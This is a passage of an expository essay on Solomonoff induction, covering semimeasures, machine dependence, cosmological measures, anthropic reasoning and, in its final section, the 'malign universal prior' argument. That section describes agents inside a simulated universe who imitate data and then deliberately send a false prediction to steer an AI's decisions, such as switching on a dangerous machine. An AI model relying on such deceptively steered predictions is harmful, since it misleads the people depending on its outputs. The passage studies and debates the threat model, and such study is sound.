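No computer can list exactly the programs that define proper probability distributions, because a program may print 01 and then run forever without printing anything else, and no general method can identify such programs in advance. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous around 1970 by including these programs.

A program that stalls after 01 contributes to the probability of 01 but not to that of 010 or 011. The values for the two continuations can therefore sum to less than the value for 01, which makes the prior a semimeasure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the sequence ends or as ignorance about what follows. Wood and colleagues prove that some probability is missing after every string, because for any program that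 prints a string x and continues, a somewhat longer program runs it until x is complete and then stops.

In return, the enlarged class has a universal member. A computer can list all the semimeasures that it can approximate from below, by computing lower bounds that rise toward the true value. A mixture of all the semimeasures on this list can also be approximated from below, so it belongs to the class. Putnam's construction does not rule this out, because it requires determining at each step whether a probability is at least 1/2, and rising lower bounds may never settle that question.

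Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that this retreat fails. To find the probability that the next symbol is 1, the reasoner must divide M(x1) by M(x). Lower bounds for both values rise during the computation, so their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the predictions could be approximated from below. Then a computer could write 1s until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, write a 0 instead, and start again. It would always reach that point, because the predictor learns any sequence that continues with 1s forever. The result would be a computable sequence that the predictor got wrong infinitely often, although it is supposed to learn every computable sequence.

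A computer can still produce estimates that converge to the right predictions, but nobody can know whether the latest estimate is closer than the one before. A forecaster with a deadline has to stop at some estimate. If she uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, she is using a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, she has no method that she can follow. Sterkenburg adds that similar arguments defeat attempts to weaken the requirement further, and concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method".

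His verdict depends on what a method is for. If a person or machine must be able to use it, the argument is decisive. Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard", an ideal for real methods to approximate, and the log-loss bound still holds for that ideal. Sterkenburg replies that someone who gives up computability could use the simpler mixture over proper probability distributions, which has no missing probability. He also thinks the advice to approximate the ideal has almost no content, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine.

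### Which universal machine?

A program that is short in one language may be long in another, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. If a Python interpreter written in Lisp takes c bits, putting it in front of any Python program makes a Lisp program c bits longer. A string's complexity in Lisp is therefore at most c bits greater than its complexity in Python, and the same holds in reverse with another constant. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), which use these two languages as their example, acknowledge that the constant may be large but say it is irrelevant for long enough strings.

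The choice of universal machine matters a great deal for short strings. If the interpreter between two machines is 1,000 bits long, their priors can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on the same string. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme case. Suppose s is the result of a million coin tosses. On a natural machine, s has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when its program is 0, and otherwise removes an initial 1 and passes the rest to the natural machine. The second machine is also universal, but s has a probability above 1/2 on it.

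Müller looked for an objective reason to prefer the natural machine. The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the natural one, while the natural machine needs all million bits of s to imitate the rigged one. He therefore considered a process in which universal machines imitate one another at random, hoping it would spend most of its time on natural machines. But the process has no stable long-run distribution. He argues that any other attempt would face a similar ambiguity, because one can always rename the strings the machines print.

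According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because they prove only results that hold for all universal machines. This is sound practice for theorems, but it gives little guidance on what to believe after any particular amount of data. Sterkenburg explains that the difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines disappears as the data grow, but if the data are fixed first, one can then choose two machines that make the difference arbitrarily large. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, likewise notes that a poor enough choice of machine makes the log-loss bounds arbitrarily large.

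Hutter recommends that a reasoner put all her scientific knowledge in front of the sequence she wants to predict. The whole string is then long compared with the interpreters that let one reasonable machine run another's programs. This helps, but someone still has to decide which machines are reasonable. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights w(i), so the reasoner must still favor some possibilities before she has any evidence.

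### Neth's dilemma

If a computable process generates the data, then with probability 1 every universal prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to one another. This is a standard reply to the worry that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Another worry is that the prior can't be computed, and a standard reply is to use approximations. Sterkenburg reports a 2023 argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that a defender cannot rely on both replies, because computable approximations need not converge.

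Suppose one forecaster uses Laplace's rule alone, while another gives half her prior to the rule and half to the hypothesis that the symbols alternate, starting with 0. After ten alternating symbols, the second forecaster is 99.96% sure of the alternation and nearly certain that the next symbol is 0, while the first gives 0 a probability of 1/2. If the alternation continues, the second will grow still more confident, and the first will stay close to 1/2 forever. Both methods are computable, so each counts as an approximation to the universal prior for some machine.

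A defender could accept only approximations that can learn the same patterns. But by Putnam's argument, each of them fails on some computable pattern, so their agreement would depend on assuming that the world does not follow such a pattern. Or she could say that the approximations are only tools for estimating her real probabilities, as a calculator is for estimating π. But a calculator's error has a known limit, while she cannot compute how far her estimates are from the ideal predictions.

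### If the world is not computable

The convergence result assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class. A reasoner who wants to leave nothing out can hardly take this for granted, even though known physics may be computable. The log-loss bound doesn't need this assumption, because it only compares the mixture with computable predictors.

If a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can print, no computable hypothesis states the exact bias, so the truth is outside the class. Laplace's rule can still learn the bias from the tosses, and it is computable, so it has some weight in the mixture. If the bias is near 1/2, the rule's total log loss over a million tosses is only about 10 bits more than that of someone who knows the bias. If the rule takes 200 bits to write, the universal prior's loss is at most about 210 bits more than that person's. Hutter shows more generally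 that the universal prior predicts a process well in the long run if any computable predictor does, even when the process is uncomputable.

In a less friendly world, an uncomputable device calculates the universal prior's prediction at each step and outputs the symbol to which the prior assigns the lower probability. A reasoner who uses the prior then loses at least one bit on every symbol, forever. For any computable predictor, her total loss is at most a constant number of bits greater than the predictor's. The predictor must therefore lose nearly as much as she does, and it can beat guessing 1/2 each time by at most a constant number of bits. Only an uncomputable predictor could do better than that.

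The weaker guarantee also requires the set of hypotheses to be countable. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) reports that, for some larger classes, one predictor can match the best member of the class in the long run while every Bayesian mixture falls short by a fixed margin. Even where the guarantee holds, it concerns only the sequence of observations, so a program can predict them well and still be wrong about the world that produces them.

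## How can probability be shared among observers in an infinite universe?

Suppose infinitely many people live in an infinite space. Each has a red or blue dot on her back, where she can't see it. One of them knows everything about her world except which inhabitant she is, and she wants to know how likely her dot is to be red.

In a finite world she could divide the number of red dots by the number of people. Here both numbers are infinite, and the share depends on the order in which she lists the people, as it did with the odd and even numbers. It approaches 1/2 if she alternates red and blue, and 2/3 if she lists the same people in the repeating order red, red, blue.

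She might instead count the dots inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. If the mix of colors is roughly the same everywhere, each color's share approaches the same limit wherever she puts the center, because moving the center only adds and removes people near the surface, who become a tiny part of the total as the sphere grows. But in some universes that cosmologists take seriously, people near the surface always remain a large part of the total.

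### Eternal inflation

Most cosmologists believe the very early universe went through inflation, a period of accelerating expansion. In many models, inflation ends in some places and continues forever in others. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares the result to boiling water. Bubbles form in the expanding space, each with its own constants of nature, and the space between them keeps growing, so new bubbles never stop forming.

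This picture could explain why the cosmological constant, which is thought to drive today's accelerating expansion, is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than physicists expect. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if the constant were more than roughly a hundred times its actual value. If the constant varies from bubble to bubble, observers will find themselves only where it is tiny. To test this explanation, physicists need to know what share of observers see each value, but every value that occurs at all occurs infinitely often.

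The same difficulty affects ordinary probabilities. *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues, 2010) asks why winning a lottery is unlikely if infinitely many people win and infinitely many lose. Cosmologists call this the measure problem. The usual remedy is a cut-off, a rule that keeps a finite part of spacetime and ignores the rest. If that part contains N₁ events of one kind and N₂ of another, their relative probability is N₁/N₂.

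One can then let the finite part grow, but the number of events in it grows exponentially, so a fixed fraction of them always lies close to the boundary. The shape of the boundary therefore affects the answer no matter how large the finite part becomes.

The proper-time cut-off, for example, counts everything that happens before a certain time, as measured by clocks that start together on an initial surface. If the number of bubbles doubles every second, then at any cut-off, twice as many bubbles have reached an age one second short of 13 billion years as have reached the full 13 billion. The cut-off therefore counts twice as many people who appear at the younger age. For people who appear a year sooner, the factor is about 2 to the power of 31 million.

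Physicists call this the youngness paradox. In realistic models the growth is far faster, and almost all observers would be what Bousso and colleagues call "Boltzmann babies", which arise from quantum fluctuations in the early universe. The group considers the proper-time cut-off refuted because we are not Boltzmann babies.

### Will time end?

Other cut-offs avoid the youngness paradox but have their own strange consequence, which Bousso and colleagues illustrate with a puzzle from the physicists Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin. A fair coin decides whether a sleeper's alarm rings after a few minutes or after two billion years. Suppose the number of people before the cut-off doubles every billion years, and 800 people fall asleep before it. Of these, 400 take the short nap, and nearly all of them wake before the cut-off. The other 400 take the long nap, but only 100 of them wake in time, because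 the other 300 fell asleep less than two billion years before the cut-off.

So 80% of the people who wake have had a short nap. A sleeper gives the short nap a probability of 1/2 when she lies down and 4/5 when she wakes, although she seems to have learned nothing by waking. Bousso and colleagues reply that she has learned that time did not end while she slept. On their view, the 300 missing sleepers really reach the end of time at the cut-off.

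How soon time is likely to end for us depends on the cut-off. The causal patch counts only events that could send a signal to the end of one particular path through spacetime, and it gives a 50% chance that time will end within 3.7 billion years. The fat geodesic counts events within a fixed distance of one freely falling path, and it gives a 50% chance within 3.3 billion years. Moving a cut-off later does not change the fraction of lives it interrupts. Bousso and colleagues also reject the view that the interruption is an artifact of sampling, because without the cut-off there is no well-defined population to sample from.

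They acknowledge that the conclusion depends on its assumptions. One could deny that the universe inflates eternally, that a purely geometric cut-off defines probabilities, or that probabilities are relative frequencies. The geometric cut-off seems the easiest to give up, since its purpose was to produce finite numbers. But a replacement would also need to predict a cosmological constant of about the observed size. The causal patch does this, but only by leaving out the same missing people.

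Keeping the cut-off while denying that time can end is worse. A sleeper who did this would pay $0.45 at bedtime for a bet that pays $1 if her nap is long, then sell it for $0.25 on waking. Like Ann with her bet on the odd tickets, she would be sure to lose money.

### Boltzmann brains

A universe whose expansion keeps accelerating eventually becomes empty, but Janssen explains that it retains a temperature just above absolute zero. Given enough time, random fluctuations can produce almost anything, including a brain that has a full set of false memories and disappears moments later. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. About 120 billion humans have lived so far, but an endless future would contain infinitely many Boltzmann brains.

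A person who thinks of herself as a random pick from everyone whose experiences match hers should conclude that she is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. But if she is one, her beliefs about physics are probably false, and she loses her reason for believing in Boltzmann brains. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability.

Some cosmologists therefore reject models in which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) applies this test to a universe that oscillates forever. The test limits how long each cycle can last. The paper estimates that a history like ours contains between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers, but the exact number hardly affects this limit.

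In *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, Nomura and Ugajin (2026) calculate probabilities from quantum mechanics without weighting by the volume of all spacetime, so they avoid the youngness paradox. But in their theory, an empty universe is more likely to be created directly than one that develops as ours did, by a factor of about e to the power of 10¹²⁰. To keep Boltzmann brains from dominating, they must assume that none arise in empty space. They argue that the temperature of empty space may describe only how a detector placed there would respond, and that there may be no physical particles from which a brain could form.

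Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, think it is a mistake to judge cosmological models by the Boltzmann brains they predict. A reasoner who spreads her belief evenly over all possible sequences of observations expects her orderly past to give way to chaos even if her universe contains no Boltzmann brains, while a reasoner with the universal prior expects the order to continue however many there are. On this view, the first reasoner's problem comes from her prior, so changing the cosmology would not fix it.

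*Realism about the external world* is a debate between the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller, who defends a similar solution. In Müller's theory, universal induction determines the probability of what a person experiences next, regardless of how many copies of her exist. McQueen objects that a person's state must include more than her conscious experience, because conscious experience alone could not make someone in dreamless sleep likely to wake. In a Boltzmann brain, this extra content may include traces of the disorder around it. The brain's state would then differ from an ordinary person's, and Müller could not argue that disintegration is unlikely to come next. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which presents Müller's theory, says it would be too strong to claim that the problem has disappeared for cosmology as a whole.

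A Boltzmann brain that used the universal prior would also expect an orderly future, and it would be wrong. So the prior can justify a person's expectations without showing that most reasoners in her position are right.

### No agreed measure

Cosmologists still disagree about how to assign these probabilities. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) reports no consensus on a natural measure, and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) argues that the problem weakens inflation's power to predict anything. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) acknowledges that the problem is not fully solved but says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. In its own model, however, every region ends up in the same vacuum state, which makes the problem milder.

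Physicists can disagree enormously about probabilities even in simple universes. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) explains that the natural measure on uniform cosmic histories has an infinite total, like an improper prior, so physicists have to add something to get probabilities. Supporters of inflation proposed a measure that makes inflation almost certain, while skeptics proposed one that gives it a chance of 1 in 10⁸⁵.

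*Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) questions whether inflation is eternal. It argues that the standard account mistakes quantum uncertainty for real random fluctuations. Theories in which quantum states collapse spontaneously do contain such fluctuations, which makes eternal inflation possible again. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) tries to derive testable predictions about where life can exist, though it says that most cosmologists consider the multiverse untestable. It also says that earlier papers in the series relied on heuristic shortcuts and neglected how the underlying physics affects the probabilities, which the new paper tries to derive.

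### Self-sampling and self-indication

Even in a finite universe, it is unclear how the number of observers should affect belief. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and makes one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Someone the machine made wakes alone in a room and wonders how the coin landed.

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist, or from some reference class of them. The probability of heads is then 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, she multiplies the probability of each world by the number of people in it who have her evidence. This gives tails twice the weight of heads, so heads has a probability of 1/3.

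Both rules have awkward results. Suppose two theories of the universe are equally well supported, but one implies a trillion times as many people in our situation as the other does. Self-indication makes us nearly certain of the theory with more people before anyone does an experiment.

Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, with equal prior probability, and a person learns that she is roughly the 120-billionth. If her reference class is all humans, this birth rank is a thousand times as likely under the smaller total, so she becomes 99.9% sure that humanity will end fairly soon. With self-indication, she would favor the larger total by a thousand to one before learning her rank, and learning it would return her to even odds.

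Self-indication can also turn a proper prior into an improper one. Suppose a reasoner gives a population of N people the probability

P(N) = 6 / (π²N²)

for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities sum to 1. When she multiplies each of them by N, the total becomes

Σ N × P(N) = (6/π²) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

The sum in brackets takes about 272 million terms to reach 20, but it grows without limit, so she can't rescale the weights to sum to 1.

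Learning her birth rank would fix the problem, because it divides each remaining weight by N again. She could also start with a prior proportional to 1/N³. But if she gives an infinite population any positive probability, self-indication makes her certain that the population is infinite. The universal prior does not help, because some enormous numbers have short programs. A population of 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ takes few bits to describe, and its size far outweighs the penalty for those bits.

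Self-sampling does not multiply by N, so it avoids this divergence. In an infinite world, however, it requires drawing one person from infinitely many, each with an equal chance, as in de Finetti's lottery.

### The cost of a location

Giving observers unequal weights avoids the problem of a fair lottery among infinitely many of them, and the universal prior offers a way to choose the weights. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and the programmer Hal Finney developed it in *UD + ASSA* (2005). The theory is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" (another term for the universal prior) plus the "absolute self-selection assumption". It applies to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change.

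As Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains, the weight of an observer-moment is the probability that a universal machine prints its description when fed random bits. He suspects that most of this weight comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that selects an observer in it. If so, an observer's weight is roughly

2^(−(bits to specify the world + bits to locate the observer)).

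For example, we can number the inhabitants of one world and write each number in binary, with enough zeros in front to show how long it is. A number with b binary digits then takes 2b − 1 bits.

| Observers | Bits to locate each | Weight of each | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The weights of all the infinitely many observers sum to 1. If the odd-numbered people have red dots, the probability of red is 3/4.

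Large populations also lose most of their influence. All the people from about the millionth onward have a combined weight of about one in a million, so a world with infinitely many people is barely more probable than the same world with only the first million.

Real people aren't numbered, so a program has to identify them in some other way, such as by location. Specifying one cubic meter and one second in the history of the observable universe by coordinates would take about 330 bits. The program also needs a rule for deriving a person's experiences from the matter there, and nobody knows how long the shortest such rule is.

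UDASSA may also give Boltzmann brains much less weight than ordinary people. Suppose it takes m bits to write out a person's memories. A random fluctuation matches them with probability about 2^(−m). The total weight of all locations is at most 1, so unless matches are unusually common at locations with short descriptions, all the matching brains together have a weight of about 2^(−m), however many there are. For a lifetime of memories m is presumably enormous, and an ordinary person's location would take far fewer bits to describe.

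### Who is easy to find?

These advantages depend on treating some identical people as more probable than others. In the table, person 1 has four times the weight of person 2. Suppose these two are the only inhabitants and have the same experiences, and each is offered a bet that pays $1 to person 1 but costs person 2 $3. Each assigns a probability of 4/5 to being person 1, so each expects to gain $0.20 and accepts, but together they lose $2.

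Nobody knows how the true shortest program would locate people. A defender can reply that room numbers are only an illustration and that the program would use something more sensible, but it might give more weight to people near some landmark that is easy to describe, and it might not even have separate parts for the world and the location. UDASSA also doesn't settle the coin toss with one or two people. Its answer agrees with self-indication if finding each person takes the same number of bits in both worlds, and with self-sampling if the shortest program picks at random among the people in a world. A supporter can therefore easily assume whichever program gives the answer she already wanted.

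The choice of universal machine matters more here than in prediction, where evidence from a long sequence can eventually overcome a poor choice. Two people with identical observations have no evidence about which of them they are, so the odds between them depend on the machine until their observations differ. A machine with a one-bit code for person 1,000,000 would make that person the most probable. UDASSA replaces the arbitrary order of the list with an arbitrary choice of machine, but it does give an answer once someone chooses a machine.

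Dai later abandoned the theory, partly for this reason. He also objected that it excludes uncomputable worlds. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) concedes that the theory gives probability zero to devices that can solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve.

### From probability to moral weight

Dai's messages from 2007, which he later reposted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, describe a game in which a scientist has uploaded a person's mind to a computer. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die, and if it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of her. All the copies must give the same answer when asked whether it landed on 0, and he will support her family if they are right.

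If every copy has equal weight, she should be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. But answering "no" helps her family in nine cases out of ten, and the number of copies doesn't affect how much good the money does, so Dai would answer "no". This doesn't prove that 91% is wrong, since she can be 91% confident and still choose the answer that is better for her family. Dai concluded that an agent needs weights on outcomes, which can express how much she cares about each one, and doesn't need an objective measure of observers.

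If an agent uses UDASSA's weights in this way, even a world with infinitely many people can have a finite total value. If each person's welfare is at most 1, the weighted total in the table's world is also at most 1, and the agent can compare acts that would otherwise both have infinite value.

But person 1 has half of the total weight, so the agent would be indifferent between giving one unit of welfare to person 1 and giving one unit to each of the infinitely many others. Locating the billionth person takes 59 bits, so a benefit to person 1 counts 2⁵⁸ times as much as the same benefit to the billionth. If programs find a simulated person by picking out atoms, thickening her computer's wires could also increase her moral weight, although she would feel no difference.

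## Could agents inside a hypothesis steer the universal prior's predictions?

A program can predict what a camera will record by generating the physical world and then finding the camera in it. Finding the camera may take many bits, so there may be a shorter program that instead generates another world, where intelligent beings evolve and choose to imitate the camera's record. As long as they imitate it perfectly, no evidence favors one program over the other. But the beings can stop whenever a false prediction would serve their purposes.

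The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2016 blog post. His *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) describes a related worry, that an agent inside a simulation might realize others are studying its behavior and change that behavior to influence them. In this debate, a malign hypothesis is one that contains agents who predict well in order to distort a later prediction. Much of the discussion has been on the forum LessWrong, where the index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

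### Christiano's argument

Christiano imagines that in 2020 people build a camera for an AI, record a long sequence of bits from it, and condition the universal prior on that record. They use the resulting predictions to make economically important decisions.

The intended hypothesis simulates the universe and reads off what the camera records. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains why the shortest such program might simulate the whole universe and not just the Earth. The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, and the universe probably had a simpler beginning than the Earth did. But the program must also pick out one camera on one planet, follow it as it moves, and convert the light that reaches it into bits, all of which are complicated to specify in terms of fundamental physics.

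The rival program starts with simple laws of its own. Christiano thinks a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could probably produce a universe rich enough for life. If life spreads, intelligent beings will eventually control most of that universe. The program also needs an output channel, a rule that turns some feature of the universe into bits. If the universe is a grid of cells, for example, the rule might read one particular cell at regular intervals.

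Over billions of years, the inhabitants could learn their laws of physics completely. They would see that a very short program generates their universe, at least in some programming languages, and therefore that their actions affect the universal prior of anyone who uses one of those languages. They could then list the simplest rules for reading bits out of their universe and arrange matter in the places those rules would read.

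The agents also need data to send through the output channel. They could simulate other universes, look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, and copy the data those people give it. They would send that copy, followed by whatever continuation suited them. If the program reads the right place, it will have predicted the camera's data perfectly up to where the continuation begins.

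Steering the predictions would give the agents influence over a universe they cannot otherwise reach. In Xu's example, people are deciding which program to write and run next. A false prediction could persuade them to run one that serves the agents' values, or even one that recreates the agents.

Vlad Mikulik restated the argument in 2018. Its premise is that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string is shorter than the program that generates the string in the intended way. Its conclusion is that the simulating program contributes most of the string's prior probability. This follows easily if the simulating program is shorter by more than a few bits, so the dispute is about the premise. Mikulik finds it very plausible that the simulating program is shorter for some strings, but doubts that it is for most.

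Xu uses an analogy to explain how the shortest description of a camera's data could involve a second universe. In a programming language where every letter has to be typed ten times, except inside quotation marks, the shortest program for any long task is a single command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python.

### Counting the bits

The weight of each hypothesis depends on its length, so the comparison is between two sums:

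intended = our laws + the camera's location and encoding

malign = other laws + the output channel + the choice of target

Specifying the agents' choice of target, this camera rather than some other source of data, takes log₂ N bits if they choose at random among N equally attractive sources. Unlikely decisions also add bits, but relatively few. For example, a strange plan that only one civilization in a thousand would adopt adds about 10 bits.

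If the two sets of laws are about equally long, the result depends on the other terms. The intended hypothesis has to distinguish the camera from every other place where a program could read bits, including the insides of stars. A camera that guides an important decision is no easier to locate than any other. The agents, however, can ignore data they have no reason to influence. Christiano notes that if one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, ignoring the rest saves them about 50 bits.

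The agents can narrow the search further by imitating data only for people whose universal machine gives the agents' universe a short program, since their plan can't work on anyone else. Supporters of the argument call this the anthropic update, because the agents reason from their own position as observers in a particular universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior. Concentrating on those lets the agents give each one a million to a billion times as much weight, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, they save another 10 bits.

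Xu also estimates how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with agents, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented it in as few as 6 bytes in one language, though another solution takes 96. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads a cell, for a total of about 16. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

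The 8 bytes are the weakest part of this estimate, because they describe an 8-by-8 square and nobody knows whether any pattern that small would ever produce intelligent life. Xu's range is also almost 8,000 bits wide, and a difference of only 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. He argues that even 1,000 bytes is little compared with the million or more bytes in the observations that an important decision would involve. But a thousand extra bytes would reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ regardless of how long the rest of the program was.

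### One false prediction

The following numbers are invented, but they show what happens if the malign hypothesis is shorter.

| Bits needed for | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 100 | 100 |
| Rule for reading the output | 200 | 50 |
| The agents' decision to attempt this | 0 | 20 |
| The choice of this camera as the target | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 300 | 250 |

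The prior odds in favor of the malign hypothesis are 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a quadrillion to one. Suppose both programs predict every bit of the camera's record with certainty. Conditioning on each bit then multiplies both weights by 1, so the odds stay the same however many bits are observed.

Now suppose the next bit will show whether a new machine is safe to switch on. The true answer is 0, but the agents send a 1. The reasoner gives 0 a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

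The log-loss bound allows this. It limits her loss to 300 bits more than the intended hypothesis's loss, which is zero. If every other program has already failed, she gave the record so far a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁰, a loss of about 250 bits. The false prediction adds another 50, for a total of 300. Once she sees the 0, she discards the malign hypothesis and predicts perfectly from then on. But an error about a dangerous machine counts the same toward the bound as an equally confident error about the weather.

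A program that predicts correctly and then switches to a false prediction need not be longer than one that simply continues, because the programmer doesn't have to write the switch into the code. As Xu argues, the code contains only the laws and the output rule, and the switch happens because the agents choose it. The hypothesis still incurs a penalty if few civilizations would make that choice, and the 20 bits in the table include that penalty.

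A reviewer of Xu's article argued that enough data would remove the problem, because the agents' hypothesis loses weight whenever they distort a prediction, so they cannot keep their influence forever. Another commenter replied that the agents could save their false predictions for important decisions on which the reasoner gets no feedback. For example, if a false prediction about an action persuades her not to take it, she may never find out that the prediction was false. If she always learned the outcome and had time to recover from a mistake, malign hypotheses would matter much less.

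### Can the agents find the output?

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, objects that the inhabitants could never learn where to put their message. He describes a machine with work tapes, on which their universe unfolds, and an output tape that the machine can write on but not read, so nothing on the work tapes depends on what the output tape contains. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple machine that writes a 0. The inhabitants might discover everything about their physics and still have no evidence about which events produce output. Cohen says that if he wanted to influence the universal prior, he could do little more than try to make the whole world develop the way he wants observers to believe it does, for example by trying to show that virtue is rewarded.

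Christiano replies that the agents only have to hit the output channel more often than the camera does by chance. The people who built the camera knew nothing about the channel either, and most rules for reading a universe would not read their camera. As an illustration, he supposes that one rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reads a given camera, while one in 2⁶⁰⁰ reads the highest-energy events in the universe. Agents who controlled those events would then have an advantage of 400 bits, before subtracting their other disadvantages. They could also use many channels at once, for instance by building enormous structures that repeat the message.

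The symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't help the reasoner much. If the agents guess the encoding backwards, every bit of their message is reversed, so their program gets the first bit of the camera's record wrong and is ruled out before it can affect the important prediction. Guessing the encoding takes one bit, and the intended hypothesis also has to specify which signal counts as a 1.

A related objection is that simple output rules start reading at the beginning of time, long before any agents exist to control what they read. But the camera also appears late in its universe, so the intended hypothesis needs a delayed start too. The program could use a short description of a large starting time, or start reading when an unusual pattern appears, which the agents can create when they are ready.

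Cohen has a second objection, which doesn't depend on the output tape. If it is so useful to concentrate on data that matter to important decisions, a short program could do this directly. It would search many universes for such data and print them, and it would contain no agents with a reason to lie. Cohen gave rough estimates for both routes:

| Step | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 |
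| The output has not yet begun when they act | 18 |
| They guess an output channel that they can control | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 |
| They decide to make a false prediction | 5 |
| **Total for the malign route** | **96** |
| **Direct search for important data** | **30** |

Both routes still have to select this camera from all the important data, so the bits needed for that cancel out. On these figures, the direct search is 66 bits shorter, and the agents have almost no influence. But Cohen was very uncertain, and his range for the output channel alone was 18 to 150 bits. During the discussion he lowered his estimate for that channel from 40 bits to 25, which still leaves the direct search 51 bits shorter.

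Christiano answers that a program can also search many universes for whatever signal agents find easiest to produce, and he thinks such a signal is much simpler to describe than "an important prediction". Cohen's first impression was that the two descriptions differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also notes that counting 20 bits for the agents' two decisions means assuming that only about one civilization in a million would try this. He finds that surprisingly low, though he admits it depends on the resources the attempt would take.

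### Would they bother?

The universal prior doesn't penalize long computations, but the agents have other uses for their computers. To steer a prediction, they have to simulate other universes and find the people who rely on the prior. Some critics think the agents would rather use that computing power for things they value in their own universe. Xu replies that the computation needed grows little with the number of targets, and that some universes may have vast computing power. He concedes that the agents could need far more computation if they have to reproduce a particular history in detail. Christiano agrees that this might make the prior harmless when someone conditions it on real data.

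The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Since nobody can compute the universal prior, agents in a computable universe cannot exactly simulate anyone who uses it. Charlie Steiner, who wrote about the argument in 2022, thinks the agents can instead simulate the other universe until just before someone first consults the prior, then copy the data that person is about to use. To continue past that point, they can consider each possible answer from the prior, which adds one bit to the length of their hypothesis for each bit of the answer. The intended hypothesis is also computable and cannot predict the answer, so Steiner thinks it needs the same number of extra bits.

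The agents could also reduce the resources they expect to spend on the attempt by leaving the decision to chance. If they make the attempt with a probability of 1%, and otherwise spend all their resources at home, they lose less than 7 bits of weight. Cohen compares them to a shopper who thinks $100 is too much for a pair of shoes. Buying the shoes with a probability of 1% reduces the expected price to $1, but it reduces the expected benefit just as much.

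Christiano replies that influence is not proportional to weight. If the malign hypotheses outweigh the intended one by 1,000 to 1, they determine 99.9% of the prediction. With half the weight, they still determine 99.8%. In the invented example, a 1% chance of trying would reduce the agents' advantage from 50 bits to about 43 and make almost no difference to the false prediction. This reply works only if the agents' hypotheses already far outweigh the alternatives. If they are competing with other malign hypotheses of similar weight, losing even one bit noticeably reduces their influence.

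Those competitors might cancel one another out, because agents in different universes want different things and about as many might push a prediction one way as the other. Agents who expected this would not try to influence the prediction. Xu answers that weight falls so quickly with length that the simplest of these universes may dominate any given version of the prior. Agents with different values will also often care about different decisions. If a hundred equally simple universes competed for the same decision, each could act with probability 1%. They might also trade acausally, cooperating without communication by working out what the others would agree to. Even perfect cancellation would not restore the intended prediction, because if half the malign weight favored 0 and half favored 1, the reasoner would assign each about 1/2, however clear the answer was under the intended hypothesis.

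Cohen doubts that the inhabitants would want to make a false prediction. If they think someone is running their universe because its output has been accurate, a false prediction might end their existence. Christiano responds that nobody has to run the program. He is describing a mathematical object that an AI might reason about abstractly. But then the agents need some reason to think their choice is connected to what the AI concludes about them, and he accepts that the argument fails if no agents reason this way.

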